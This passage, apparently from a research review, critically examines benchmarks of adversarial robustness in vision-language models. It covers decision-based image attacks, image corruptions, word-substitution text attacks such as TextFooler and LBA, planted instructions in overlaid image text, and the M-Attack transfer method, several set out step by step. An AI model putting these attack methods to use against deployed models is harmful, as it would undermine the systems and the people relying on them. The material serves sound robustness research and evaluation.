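The distances support this explanation. On MiniGPT-4's perception items, the average distance was 1.69 after PAR and 0.00 after SurFree. On its hallucination items, PAR alone reduced the distance to 0.21. The Boundary Attack reduced it to 0.03, which is equivalent to changing about 60 of the image's 150,528 values by one step. An image at a distance of zero is the original photograph, so the attack "succeeded" without visibly changing the image and, in many cases, without changing it at all.

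PAR can only get that close to the original if the model keeps giving wrong answers as the noise is removed. With Shi and colleagues' settings, it makes four passes, using patches of 56, 28, 14 and then 7 pixels. If the model answers wrongly half the time whatever it sees, each pass cleans about half of the remaining noisy area. After four passes, about one sixteenth of the area is still noisy, and the distance is about a quarter of its starting value. The starting distance is probably also small, because an unstable model tends to fail at one of the first, weakest noise levels.

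There is a duller explanation. If the attack included items that MiniGPT-4 had already answered wrongly, each of them would count as an immediate success at a distance of zero. The paper doesn't state whether Zhang and colleagues excluded such items, but its numbers suggest that they did:

- LLaVA and Moe-LLaVA scored zero on the clean hallucination items. If wrong answers counted as successful attacks, both would have a rate of 100% instead of a dash.
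- With those items included, the success rate could never be lower than the share of items that scored zero before the attack. OpenFlamingo-V2's 1% would then require almost perfect answers about hallucinated objects, and six models would have needed a non-zero score on at least 87% of the knowledge items.
- The benchmark contains about 26,736 images from these attacks. If the published rates applied to all 2,550 items on every model, there would be about 18,000 successes, or some 54,000 images if each success produced one image per attack. A total of 26,736 would fit if the models had answered only about half of the items correctly at the start.

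None of this is conclusive, and the last point depends on a guess about how the group counted images. But if the exclusion happened, the near-zero distances mean that MiniGPT-4 answered correctly once and then gave a wrong answer to practically the same picture. The model may have chosen its words randomly, or the software that recorded the first answer may have differed slightly from the software that ran the attack.

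*MAA* (2025), which tests transfer attacks on MiniGPT-4 and Llama 3.2, also notes that large vision-language models give different responses to the same input at different times. To compare the attacks fairly, it measures each one against the clean-image answers from all the attacks' runs. It doesn't report how often the answers differ.

MiniGPT-4 uses BLIP-2's image encoder unchanged, so both models start with the same information about a noisy picture. But the attack success rate was 47% for BLIP-2 and 91% for MiniGPT-4, and BLIP-2's perception items still had an average distance of 25.16 after PAR. The difference must arise after the encoder, in the connecting module, the language model or the method for choosing output words. This is another reason to consider the 91% weak evidence that MiniGPT-4 perceives noisy images poorly.

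Its answers weren't equally unstable on all types of question. On commonsense items the rate was 65%, so about a third of the answers stayed the same through as many as 100 noisy queries. Those answers must have been very stable, or easy to guess from the question.

### Mild instability may also flatter SurFree

Random errors in a model's answers affect the three searches differently. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 5% of the time to an image it normally gets right. PAR gains little, because it mistakenly removes the noise from only one sensitive patch in twenty. The Boundary Attack needs two wrong answers in a row to advance by mistake, and in the setup of Shi and colleagues its first inward step covers only 0.3% of the distance. SurFree tests up to six angles per direction at its default settings, so it has up to a 26% chance of at least one false success in each direction. One false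 success at 30° shortens the distance by 13%. Over hundreds of queries, these errors could bring SurFree almost all the way back to the original image.

BLIP-2's knowledge results have this pattern, with average distances of 12.87 after PAR, 6.79 after the Boundary Attack and 0.10 after SurFree. But reading text may itself be fragile, because a single misread character can make an answer wrong. SurFree may be good at finding the tiny change that causes the misreading.

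Two quick checks would help separate these explanations. The attacker could send each finished image ten more times to see whether the answer is reliably wrong, and send the unaltered image 100 times to see how often the score drops to zero without any attack. Zhang and colleagues report neither check. Until someone runs them, the distances after SurFree are best read as lower limits on the change needed to fool these models reliably.

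### Do architecture and ordinary accuracy explain the differences?

Zhang and colleagues also looked for features that make a model robust. They grouped the models by number of trained parameters, connecting module, language model and amount of training data. They acknowledge that the models differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison, and most of the groups contain only one model.

The models' scores don't support the reported finding that robustness improves when training adjusts the image encoder as well as the language model. The evidence given for it is that ShareGPT4V scored 0.59, against an average of 0.52 for LLaVA, LLaVA-1.5 and InternLM-XComposer. But LLaVA-1.5, by far the closest match to ShareGPT4V in design, scored 0.58, and mPLUG-owl, the only other model with an adjusted encoder, scored 0.19.

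The comparison of connecting modules has a similar problem. MiniGPT-4 is the only model of one type, so its unstable answers determine that type's result. LLaVA, which scored 0.37, represents models whose language model was fully retrained, but LLaVA-1.5 has the same basic design and scored 21 points higher.

The six Vicuna-based models in the comparison score between 0.09 and 0.58, with an average of 0.42. The language models behind BLIP-2, OpenFlamingo-V2, Moe-LLaVA and InternLM-XComposer each appear in only one model, with scores from 0.53 to 0.86. Scores vary so much among the Vicuna-based models that a single model can't show what its language model contributes. The researchers also compared five models by amount of training data and found no clear relationship with the scores.

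Across the fourteen models, scores on clean images correlated at 0.51 with robustness to the decision-based attacks. Differences in clean-image performance therefore account for about a quarter of the variation in robustness (0.51² ≈ 0.26). With fourteen models, the usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.03 to 0.82, so the data are compatible with no relationship. Zhang and colleagues fairly describe the predictive power as low.

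If the correlation is real, stability could explain it. A model that answers consistently will tend to do well on the clean test and be harder to break with repeated attempts. Or, if the attack did include items that models had already answered incorrectly, more accurate models would automatically have higher robustness scores.

### Closed and newer models

Zhang and colleagues didn't run these attacks on the benchmark's two closed models, GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision. They tested both only for content bias, citing limited access. At the full budget, running one attack on all 2,550 items would have taken 3.8 million queries.

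No later benchmark seems to have run decision-based attacks on a similarly broad set of newer models. Ai and colleagues used HopSkipJump and QEBA as baselines for HardPatch, but they tested only a few open models and measured results by text similarity. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (2024) covers three of the fourteen models here, InstructBLIP, mPLUG-owl and VPGTrans, but it tests a different kind of attack, whose search relies on a prior guess about how the victim model behaves. Much of the more recent work, including *MAA* and *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, concerns transfer attacks.

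BlackboxBench, a public collection of attack code, includes thirteen decision-based methods, among them HopSkipJump, RayS and QEBA, none of which Zhang and colleagues tried. A lack of software is therefore probably not what prevents a fair ranking of today's models, but each method would still need a rule for scoring free text and some protection against unstable answers.

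## How much do image corruptions harm models when nothing is searched for?

In *B-AVIBench*, Zhang and colleagues count fixed corruptions such as blur and noise as attacks because they require no access to the model's internals. Most research on corruptions does not classify them this way. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) places its corruption tests in a non-adversarial tradition that began with ImageNet-C, a set of standard distortions for testing image classifiers. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) also separate their work from research on adaptive attackers. Whether a study reports average or worst-case damage matters more than whether it calls corruptions attacks.

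### An average is not a worst case

Suppose a model recognises ten photographs, and an attacker has three corruptions. Blur makes the model fail only on the first photograph, noise only on the second and fog only on the third. The average failure rate over the 30 altered images is 10%. An attacker who tries all three on every photograph and keeps whatever works succeeds on 30% of them. If L(i, k) is 1 when corruption k makes the model fail on image i, and 0 otherwise, the two measures are:

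average = mean of L(i, k) over all i and k

worst case on the list = mean over i of [max over k of L(i, k)]

An adaptive search isn't limited to the list, so even the second figure may be too low for a determined attacker.

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, measured both quantities with much gentler changes. They made 27 versions of each image, with sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels, light cropping or padding, slight shrinking, rotation by 30° and overlaid text. They also turned off the random choice of words. On NaturalBench, a collection of simple questions about photographs, the results were:

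| Model | Altered images with a changed answer | Images with at least one changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 23% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 6% | 32% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 7% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9% | 52% |

If answer changes were spread randomly across images, a 7% rate over 27 versions would affect 86% of images at least once (1 − 0.93²⁷). The measured figure is 36%, which means that the same fragile images change repeatedly while most images keep their answer in every version. These figures include answers that changed from wrong to right, so an attacker's success rate would be lower. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports a similar worst case for the newer Qwen3-VL-2B, whose answer changed on 38% of images under at least one harmless alteration.

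### Small average drops in B-AVIBench

Zhang and colleagues took their 19 corruptions from ImageNet-C, at the first, third and fifth of its five severity levels. They report the score drop rate, which is the fall in the task score divided by the score on the clean images. It ranged from 7% for MiniGPT-4 and Otter to 17% for mPLUG-owl. (MiniGPT-4's first place here and last place in the decision-based test probably both come from unstable answers.) By corruption, the averages over all fourteen models were:

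| Score drop rate | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| 15% to 18% | Elastic distortion (18%), glass blur (17%), shot noise and defocus blur (16%), Gaussian noise and zoom blur (15%) |
| 9% to 13% | Impulse noise, speckle noise, motion blur and pixelation (13%), Gaussian blur (12%), snow (11%), JPEG compression (9%) |
| 0% to 7% | Contrast and spatter (7%), fog and brightness (2%), saturation (1%), frost (0%) |

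Elastic distortion stretches and squeezes parts of the picture. Glass blur swaps nearby pixels, which looks like a view through frosted glass. Frost lays ice crystals over the picture but caused no drop, which is odd because snow also hides parts of the picture and caused an 11% drop. Zhang and colleagues don't comment on the difference.

They suggest that the drops are small because the models trained on so many images. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) gives a similar explanation, that common corruptions are already frequent in the training data. This is plausible for fog and brightness, which vary a lot in ordinary photographs, but neither paper tests it.

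Some questions are also easy to answer without the picture. When Saxena and colleagues removed the images from MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, the average accuracy of nine models fell from 88% to about 42%. A corruption that destroyed every image would therefore produce a score drop rate of only about 53%, and a drop of 18% would be a third of what the images contribute. *B-AVIBench* doesn't test models without images, so its small drops may understate how much visual information the models lose.

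### Which corruptions do the most harm?

*VLM-RobustBench* (March 2026) covers eleven open models. Saxena and colleagues applied 42 corruptions at three severities each, plus seven simple operations such as flipping the image, for 133 settings in total. They used 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a harder test of professional knowledge with ten options per question. The main comparison leaves out two models that write out their reasoning before answering.

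On MMBench, a six-fold enlargement did the most damage to all nine remaining models, lowering their scores by 26 to 34 percentage points. Strong elastic distortion lowered scores by 23 to 29 points. Heavy JPEG compression lowered those of the Qwen and InternVL families by less than one point on average. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They suggest that distortions that move pixels disrupt the small patches into which the image encoder cuts a picture, while changes in colour or compression leave the patches in order.

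The enlargement result is more likely to come from cropping than from the models' sensitivity to enlargement itself. Enlarging a picture keeps all its detail, and shrinking it to 15% of its size, which does destroy detail, lowered scores by only 5 to 10 points. If the software cropped the enlarged image back to its original size, the model would have seen only 1/36 of the scene, and the result would be weak evidence of fragility. Elastic distortion is a safer example because it doesn't have this problem and was also the most harmful corruption in *B-AVIBench*, which tested an entirely different set of models.

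Mild glass blur lowered scores by 8 points on average, more than most corruptions did at full strength. Saxena and colleagues argue from this that visible severity is a poor guide to harm. But stronger glass blur did less damage than mild glass blur, which suggests a problem with the severity scale. The listed settings change only the amount of blurring, from 0.5 to 1.3. If the software swapped pixels over the same distance each time, more blurring would smooth out the scrambled pixels, and the "low" setting would be the harshest of the three.

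Flipping the picture upside down lowered the score by 10 points, and mirroring it lowered the score by 7. Some of the lost points were for correct answers that were marked wrong. If a question asks what is on the left, mirroring the picture changes the right answer, but the answer key still lists the original one.

Blur was the most harmful corruption family when *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models on Bench-C, which applies 19 corruptions at five severities. Bench-C's questions rely more on maps, charts and web pages than ordinary tests do, so the loss of small print may explain much of blur's effect.

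Random noise did little harm to a current open model. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) trained a connecting module for the language model GLM-5.3 and tested it on 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions. Accuracy was 62.9% on clean images and 63.2% with noise of standard deviation 0.10, a typical change of about 25 steps out of 255. Accuracy without any image was 41.9%, so the model was using the pictures. Noise of 0.25 lowered accuracy by 5.6 points on a subset of 180 questions. In *B-AVIBench*, the Boundary Attack made its targets fail on perception questions with typical changes of only about 7 steps. The models differ too much for an exact comparison, but this result gives an idea of how much a search can achieve with a small perturbation.

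### Are larger or more accurate models more robust?

The MMBench results for the nine models, in percentage points, show how much the average drop can differ from the drop in the worst setting. The mean drops are calculated from the relative errors that Saxena and colleagues publish.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Mean drop over 133 settings | Drop in the worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 1.9 | 26.3 |
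| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 | 2.5 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 1.7 | 29.4 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 3.5 | 30.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 2.7 | 29.4 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5 | 2.4 | 33.1 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 2.1 | 33.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3 | 2.8 | 32.1 |

Model size hardly predicts the worst case. The mean drop is slightly smaller for the largest model in each family, but with only two or three models per family, this is weak evidence. On MMMU-Pro, the Qwen family shows the opposite trend, and its largest model loses the most. Images add 17 points to that model's accuracy but only 7 to the 4B model's, so corrupting them can remove more of its accuracy.

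Image corruption can also remove most of the benefit a model gets from reasoning before it answers. On MMMU-Pro, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.0% on clean images, and the ordinary version scored 35.2%. Under the corruption settings that hurt each one most, they scored 26.9% and 26.2%, so the gap shrank from 14.8 percentage points to 0.7.

In Bench-C, models with higher clean accuracy tended to lose more points under corruption, with a correlation of 0.88 across the 13 models. Qwen2.5-VL was the most accurate at 66.7% and lost the most, 11.5 points. Emu3-Chat scored 35.2% and lost 4.1 points. This smaller loss doesn't make Emu3-Chat more robust, because a model that guesses has little accuracy to lose. If guessing scores 25%, as with four options, Emu3-Chat lost about 40% of its accuracy above chance and Qwen2.5-VL lost about 28%.

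Smaller studies are inconclusive. Erol (*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, 2026) blurred 100 images that a 0.5-billion-parameter model and a compressed 7-billion-parameter model had both answered correctly. Each model then got three wrong, far too few to compare them. Rehman and Shafique (*BRUCE*, 2026) tested models on chemistry and mathematics questions and also conclude that clean accuracy doesn't reliably predict robustness as corruption grows.

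### Stable accuracy, unstable answers

Accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change, because wrong answers that become right offset right answers that become wrong. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B scored higher in 74% of the corrupted settings than it did on clean images. In an average setting, about 13 of the 532 questions went from right to wrong and about 15 from wrong to right. All settings are compared with the same clean run, so if that run happened to score a little low, most corrupted settings would appear to improve accuracy. An attacker who only wants to spoil correct answers can still use the 13 failures.

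Sui and colleagues designed Bench-C to capture such changes. They started with 4,000 questions and kept 849, chosen mostly because three small models' answers to them varied under corruption. The results therefore exaggerate how often corruption matters in ordinary use. Over all corrupted images, 12.0% of answers went from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points, but 16.9% of answers changed between right and wrong.

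Most of the gains look like luck. About 24% of all answers changed, so wrong answers that changed make up roughly 12% of the total. Around two fifths of those became right, which is close to the third expected from random switching among four options. Sui and colleagues also read the gains as instability, since stronger corruption corrected more wrong answers but made even more right ones wrong.

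They also measured damage that doesn't change the answer, such as when the correct option loses probability but still ranks first. When the answer stayed correct, the correct option's probability fell by only 0.02 on average. The drop may be much larger on some images, but on this evidence most of the harm is visible in the replies.

### Closed models

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 560 NaturalBench images. Shifting the image sideways by up to 16 pixels changed at least one answer on 19% of images for GPT-4o and 17% for Gemini, similar to the results for the open models. Across all 27 alterations, the figures rise to 93% and 49%, mainly because of overlaid text with instructions on what to answer. Some of these instructions were opposites, so a model that followed them had to change its answer at least once. Answer changes caused by these instructions shouldn't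 count as evidence of poor vision, because the instructions are planted rather than a form of image corruption.

The evidence for closed models released in 2025 comes from tests on charts. *Losing the Plot* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy on clean charts, at 88%, and was robust to JPEG compression. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell to 45% under strong motion blur and 51% under strong defocus blur. Reading a chart depends on small labels and thin lines, so blur would probably reduce accuracy less on a question about a dog. The models also kept answering, often wrongly, when the corruption made a chart almost unreadable for people.

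There seem to be no published corruption tests of the closed models of 2026. Cost is a weaker reason for skipping these tests than for skipping decision-based attacks. Running all 133 settings of *VLM-RobustBench* on both sets of questions would take about 186,000 queries, a twentieth of what one decision-based attack could use on all of *B-AVIBench*.

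## What can be done by changing only the question?

An attacker can leave the image alone and change only the text. Even the smallest text edit changes a letter that anyone can see. Instead of staying within a limit on pixel values, a text attack usually has to preserve the meaning, so that a reader would take the edited text as the same question.

Changing only the question poses a narrower threat than changing the image, because someone who types the question could ask a different one. The threat comes mainly from people who can alter the standing instruction that an application adds to every question. Text attacks also show the effects of careless typing, and the stated main purpose of *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is to simulate ordinary users' mistakes.

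### Finding the words that matter

Most text attacks began as attacks on classifiers of reviews or news stories. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced one of the best known, TextFooler, which works as follows:

1. The attacker deletes one word at a time and records how far the model's confidence in the right answer falls. The importance of a word w in a text X is I(w) = F(X) − F(X without w), where F is that confidence. If the deletion changes the answer, the attacker adds the rise in confidence in the new answer.
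2. The attacker skips function words such as "the" and starts with the most important word that remains.
3. The attacker collects up to 50 near-synonyms, keeps those that are the same part of speech, and rejects any that move the whole sentence too far from its original meaning, as measured by text similarity.
4. If any replacement changes the answer, the attacker picks the one that best preserves the meaning and stops. Otherwise the attacker keeps the replacement that lowers the confidence most and goes on to the next word.

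TextFooler reduced the accuracy of BERT, a language model often used for classification, from 86.0% to 11.5% on film reviews of about 20 words. On average, it changed 17% of the words in a review and used 166 queries.

An output-only attacker can't see the confidence. Zhu and colleagues get round this by attacking an instruction P that many questions share. They look for the edit δ that does the most damage over all of them:

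maximise Σ L(f(P + δ, xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over all questions i

Here f is the model's reply, yᵢ is the right answer to question xᵢ, and L measures the error.

Suppose an application shows a model 50 animal photographs and asks, "What animal is this? Choose the best answer from the following choices: dog, cat, horse." The model gets 45 right. Without the word "best" it gets 44 right, and without "choices" only 36, so "choices" matters more. The attacker then tries replacing "choices". The model gets 44 right with "options", 41 with "alternatives" and 30 with "selections", so the attacker keeps "selections" and moves on to the next word.

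Each reply is only right or wrong, but the average over 50 replies changes in steps of 2% and can stand in for a confidence score. However, testing each edit takes 50 queries. Zhu and colleagues needed about 100 passes through a dataset for each finished instruction, which would be 5,000 queries here.

### Ten ways to edit an instruction

For *B-AVIBench*, Zhang and colleagues took over the seven attacks in *PromptRobust*, added three more, and ran all ten on their fourteen open models. The examples in this table are made-up edits of the instruction above, and the last column is the average score drop rate:

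| Attack | Edit | Example | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | Misspells words | Choose the bset answer | 26% |
| DeepWordBug | Misspells words | Chooe the best answer | 37% |
| Pruthi | Misspells at most two words | Choose the best anwser from the folowing choices | 46% |
| BertAttack | Swaps in words that fit the context | Choose the first answer | 42% |
| TextFooler | Swaps in near-synonyms | Choose the finest reply | 67% |
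| PWWS | Swaps in near-synonyms | Pick the best response | 65% |
| StressTest | Adds an empty phrase | …and true is true | 25% |
| CheckList | Adds ten random letters and digits | …x7Rk02mQv9 | 30% |
| Input-reduction | Deletes words, least important first | Choose answer following choices | 38% |
| Semantic | Rephrases the whole instruction | Which of these options is right? | 4% |

Scores fell by 38% on average overall, more than twice the drop that image corruptions caused in any of the models. LLaVA-1.5 lost the least, 27%, and OpenFlamingo-V2 the most, 51%. But TextFooler, the strongest attack, cut LLaVA-1.5's score by 67%, the same as the average for all fourteen models.

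OpenFlamingo-V2 was the hardest model to break with decision-based image attacks. Moe-LLaVA was the second hardest, but it lost 50% when only the question was changed. Across the fourteen models, robustness to the two kinds of attack has a correlation of about −0.4. That is too weak to show a real trade-off with so few models, but it gives no reason to expect a model that resists one kind of attack to resist the other.

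Zhang and colleagues conclude from the 4% that the models cope well with the varied ways people phrase instructions, but the figure is probably an average over ordinary rewordings, whereas TextFooler's 67% comes from searching for the worst edit. The rephrasing attack probably involves no search. Zhu and colleagues describe writing instructions in six languages and translating them into English. LLaMA-Adapter V2 scored 1% higher with the rephrased instructions, which would be unlikely if the attack had picked the most harmful ones.

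### A misunderstanding, a different task or the wrong format?

Zhang and colleagues attacked only wording shared across a whole task, such as the instruction to choose from a list, and excluded tasks where each question has its own text. Their attack leaves a question such as "What animal is this?" unchanged. A lower score could then have several causes.

Editing the question can lower a model's score in at least three ways. The model may misunderstand the task and call the dog a cat. If an edit turns "best" into "biggest", the model may answer "horse", which is a reasonable reply to the new instruction. Or it may write "A Labrador is asleep on a rug", which is true but names nothing on the list, so a strict scoring rule could mark it wrong. Only the first reply is clearly a failure of understanding. Zhang and colleagues publish score drops and a few example replies, but no breakdown of the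 errors by type.

The misspelling results help rule out the possibility that scores fell because the attack changed the task. The Pruthi attack alters at most two words and leaves short words and the last word alone, yet it lowered scores by 46%. Almost any reader would know what "Choose the best anwser" means. StressTest removes nothing from the instruction, but it lowered BLIP-2's score by 49% and OpenFlamingo-V2's by 48%, though LLaVA's fell by only 7%. These drops reflect real fragility, whether the models misunderstood the instruction or merely answered in the wrong form. TextFooler's larger drop is harder to interpret, because replacing a word with a near-synonym in the wrong sense can change the task.

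A result from Zhu and colleagues suggests that answer format matters. In their tests, language models lost about a third of their score under attack when given only instructions, and 21% when three solved examples were added. The examples show what an answer should look like even if the instruction is garbled, but they also make the task clearer. A more direct test would have a person or a language model read the failed replies and count how many describe the picture correctly.

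### Rewording the whole question

Ordinary rewordings seem more harmful when they apply to the question itself and the attacker can choose among several. Rosenfeld and colleagues had a language model write ten versions of each question in NaturalBench. Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer at least once on 33% of the questions. For example, it answered yes to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" but no to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?" The model always output its most probable words, so random variation can't explain the change.

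Based on the published figures, an attacker who tried all ten versions of each question could spoil an estimated 28% of the model's correct answers without using misspellings or odd synonyms. The model answered 78.7% of the original questions correctly. The 67% of questions with stable answers had an accuracy of 85%, so they account for 57 of those 78.7 percentage points. The remaining 22 points, about 28% of the correct answers, come from questions whose answer changed under some rewording.

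Some of those changes may be legitimate, since rewording a question can change its meaning. *RECAP* (2026) had GPT-4 reword questions from a visual hallucination test as freely as possible, and reports a mean rejection rate of 8%. At that rate, more than half of all sets of ten rewordings would contain at least one faulty version.

*Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, a closed model, on 1,000 long questions about images. Misspellings, word replacements and sentence-level edits each changed its response in more than 30% of cases. Larger models changed their responses more often, which the paper attributes to their ability to spot the errors. The 30% is not an attack success rate, because a response that mentions a typing mistake and then answers correctly still counts as changed.

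### LBA, a hard-label attack on language models

None of the searches described so far starts from a single question and a single final answer. Hard-label text attacks do, and a recent one appeared in July 2026. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, apply the strategy of the Boundary Attack to text, repairing a damaged input while the answer stays wrong:

1. The attacker replaces random words with synonyms until the label changes, then restores as many of the original words as possible.
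2. The attacker picks one of the words that are still altered and tries another synonym.
3. Before sending the new text, the attacker estimates its promise as A × Q. A reflects how often changes at that position have flipped the label so far. Q combines closeness in meaning, the number of altered words, grammar and fluency.
4. Promising texts are more likely to go to the model, but the attacker occasionally sends a weaker one. If the label is still wrong, the attacker again tries to restore original words.

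Earlier methods usually finalize one word before moving to the next, so an early choice can rule out a better combination. LBA can revisit any word it has changed, and its estimate of which positions matter improves with each successful query.

The table shows results for short film reviews and longer Yelp reviews, which the models had to label as positive or negative:

| Model | Film reviews, success within 50 queries | Words changed | Yelp reviews, success within 200 queries | Words changed |
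|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 89.6% | 14.9% | 63.1% | 12.9% |
| Vicuna | 96.6% | 11.4% | 74.7% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o | 71.7% | 19.8% | 50.7% | 22.3% |

As with the image attacks in *B-AVIBench*, all the hard-label attacks in the comparison start with the same method and therefore have the same success rate. LBA differs by changing fewer words. On GPT-4o's film reviews, the next best method changed 32% of the words. It is unclear which model the last row describes, because Guo and colleagues list the version as GPT-4o-mini-tts, which is the name of a small text-to-speech model.

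Many of LBA's altered film reviews no longer meant quite the same thing. Ten volunteers labelled 50 of them, and their labels matched the original ones only 70.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Where the labels differed, the attacked model may have been right to change its answer. The volunteers matched 90.6% of the labels on long reviews, probably because a long text has more intact words. One published example changes a restaurant's "top notch" service to "top buttocks", which contradicts the claim that these edits are imperceptible.

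LBA seems to have no equivalent for vision-language models. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) classes most of the black-box attacks in its summary table as attacks on image and text together. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) covers hard-label attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as text classifiers, though both models can also process images.

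A visual question also allows such an attack few edits. At the rates in the table, it could change one or two words of a ten-word question, and one of those might well name the object the question is about. "What beast is this?" is still about the dog, but few questions have many such substitutes. A mild rewriting rule, such as changing "What is" to "What's", which *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025) mentions, keeps the meaning but offers only a handful of variants.

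Results on a language model are also weak evidence about the vision-language models built on it. Zhu and colleagues' attacks cut Vicuna-13B's score by 69% and Flan-T5-large's by only 13%. In *B-AVIBench* the order is reversed. LLaVA-1.5, which uses a smaller Vicuna, lost 27%, and BLIP-2, which uses a larger Flan-T5, lost 50%. The tasks and later training differ, but LBA's success rate on Vicuna is clearly a poor guide to its success rate on LLaVA.

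### Do the content-bias questions measure bias?

The only part of *B-AVIBench* that covers closed models is its nine sets of content-bias questions. The benchmark reports a model's accuracy on them as a robustness score. Every question demands a one-word answer, yes or no:

- Six sets cover unsafe content (harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and violence), with 200 images each. The question is whether the image shows that kind of content.
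- The culture set has 800 images of weddings and funerals in China, Japan, Africa and the United States, and the model has to recognise the occasion.
- The race set has 300 images of Black, white and Asian people. The questions ask whether the person could be, for example, poor, crime-prone or artistic.
- The gender set has 1,000 images of people in ten occupations. The questions ask whether the occupation is more suitable for men, or for women.

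GeminiProVision had the highest average accuracy of the sixteen models, 0.78, and GPT-4V scored 0.66. The average covers eleven rows because race takes up three. "Yes" appears to be the right answer in seven rows and "no" in the other four, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 7/11, or 0.64, just below GPT-4V.

LLaVA scored exactly 0.64. Its accuracy was 100% on unsafe images, 2% on race and 3% on gender. If every reply was either yes or no, the accuracies translate into these shares of yes answers:

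| Model | Unsafe images (yes is right) | Race (no is right) | Gender (no is right) | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 100% | 98% | 97% | 0.64 |
| OpenFlamingo-V2 | 100% | 96% | 91% | 0.66 |
| mPLUG-owl | 76% | 75% | 71% | 0.58 |
| ShareGPT4V | 66% | 13% | 11% | 0.74 |
| GPT-4V | 51% | 15% | 8% | 0.66 |
| GeminiProVision | 76% | 26% | 6% | 0.78 |

LLaVA and OpenFlamingo-V2 answered yes almost regardless of the question. mPLUG-owl answered yes about three quarters of the time, again with little difference between the columns. Zhang and colleagues name LLaVA and OpenFlamingo-V2 as the best detectors of unsafe content, but the unsafe sets contain no harmless images, so the test could not reveal false alarms.

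LLaVA's gender score is not evidence of a stereotype either. The benchmark's total of 55,000 questions matches its image counts if each gender image has one question about men and one about women, each in ten wordings. In that case, a model with a consistent stereotype would answer yes to one and no to the other, and score 50%. LLaVA scored 3%, so it must nearly always have answered yes both when asked whether a job suits men better and when asked whether it suits women better.

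The wording of the race questions is also flawed. They ask whether a person "could" be poor or artistic, and anyone could, so "yes" is literally the correct answer for every person pictured. Bias would show up as a difference between groups, but LLaVA's accuracy was 2% for all three groups.

Zhang and colleagues report one such difference, hidden in the published averages. GeminiProVision was about 30% more likely to judge a Black person poor than a white person. If that means 30 percentage points, this trait, one of five, would by itself produce a 6-point gap in overall accuracy. The actual gap is only 4 points (72% for Black people and 76% for white people), so in that case the other traits must have partly cancelled it out.

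GPT-4V's low average comes mainly from its accuracy of 4% on hate, 19% on self-harm and 36% on harassment. On race and gender, its accuracy was between 84% and 92%, and it differed by at most one percentage point between racial groups. The model may have missed what the pictures showed, or recognized it but not classed them as "hate", a category on which BLIP-2 and InternLM-XComposer also scored 3% or less. It may also have declined to answer, which would presumably count as an error. The published scores don't separate these cases.

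## How do output-only attacks compare with attacks that have more access?

An output-only attacker finds adversarial pixel changes by trial and error on the victim model, while a transfer attacker computes them using a surrogate model's gradients and doesn't need to query the victim until the image is finished. Transfer attacks have generally worked better on closed models, and they still work on several released in 2026.

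### Aligning an image with a target

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, introduced a targeted transfer attack called M-Attack. Its surrogates are three CLIP image encoders. Suppose the attacker wants the victim to describe a photograph of a dog as a child eating cake:

1. The attacker takes a random crop covering at least half of the dog photograph and enlarges it to full size, then does the same with a photograph of a child eating cake.
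2. Each encoder turns both crops into vectors, and the attacker computes the cosine between them.
3. The gradient shows which way each pixel value should move to raise the average cosine. The attacker takes a small step that way and trims any change larger than ε.
4. The attacker repeats this 300 times with new crops.

In symbols, the attacker maximises

(1/m) Σ cos(fⱼ(crop of x′), fⱼ(crop of t)), summed over encoders j = 1, …, m

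where x′ is the altered image and t the target image. If an encoder gave the dog the vector (1, 0) and the cake (0, 1), the cosine would be 0. A perturbation that moved the dog's vector to (0.6, 0.8) would raise it to 0.8, though a person would still see a dog. No language model takes part in the calculation. The attacker relies on the victim's own encoder being fooled in the same way, and on its language model describing what the encoder reports.

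The cropping matters a great deal. When Li and colleagues matched whole images instead, they got the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the commercial models, presumably because the perturbation had fitted quirks of the surrogates that the commercial models didn't share. Using one encoder instead of three cut the success rate by about 40%.

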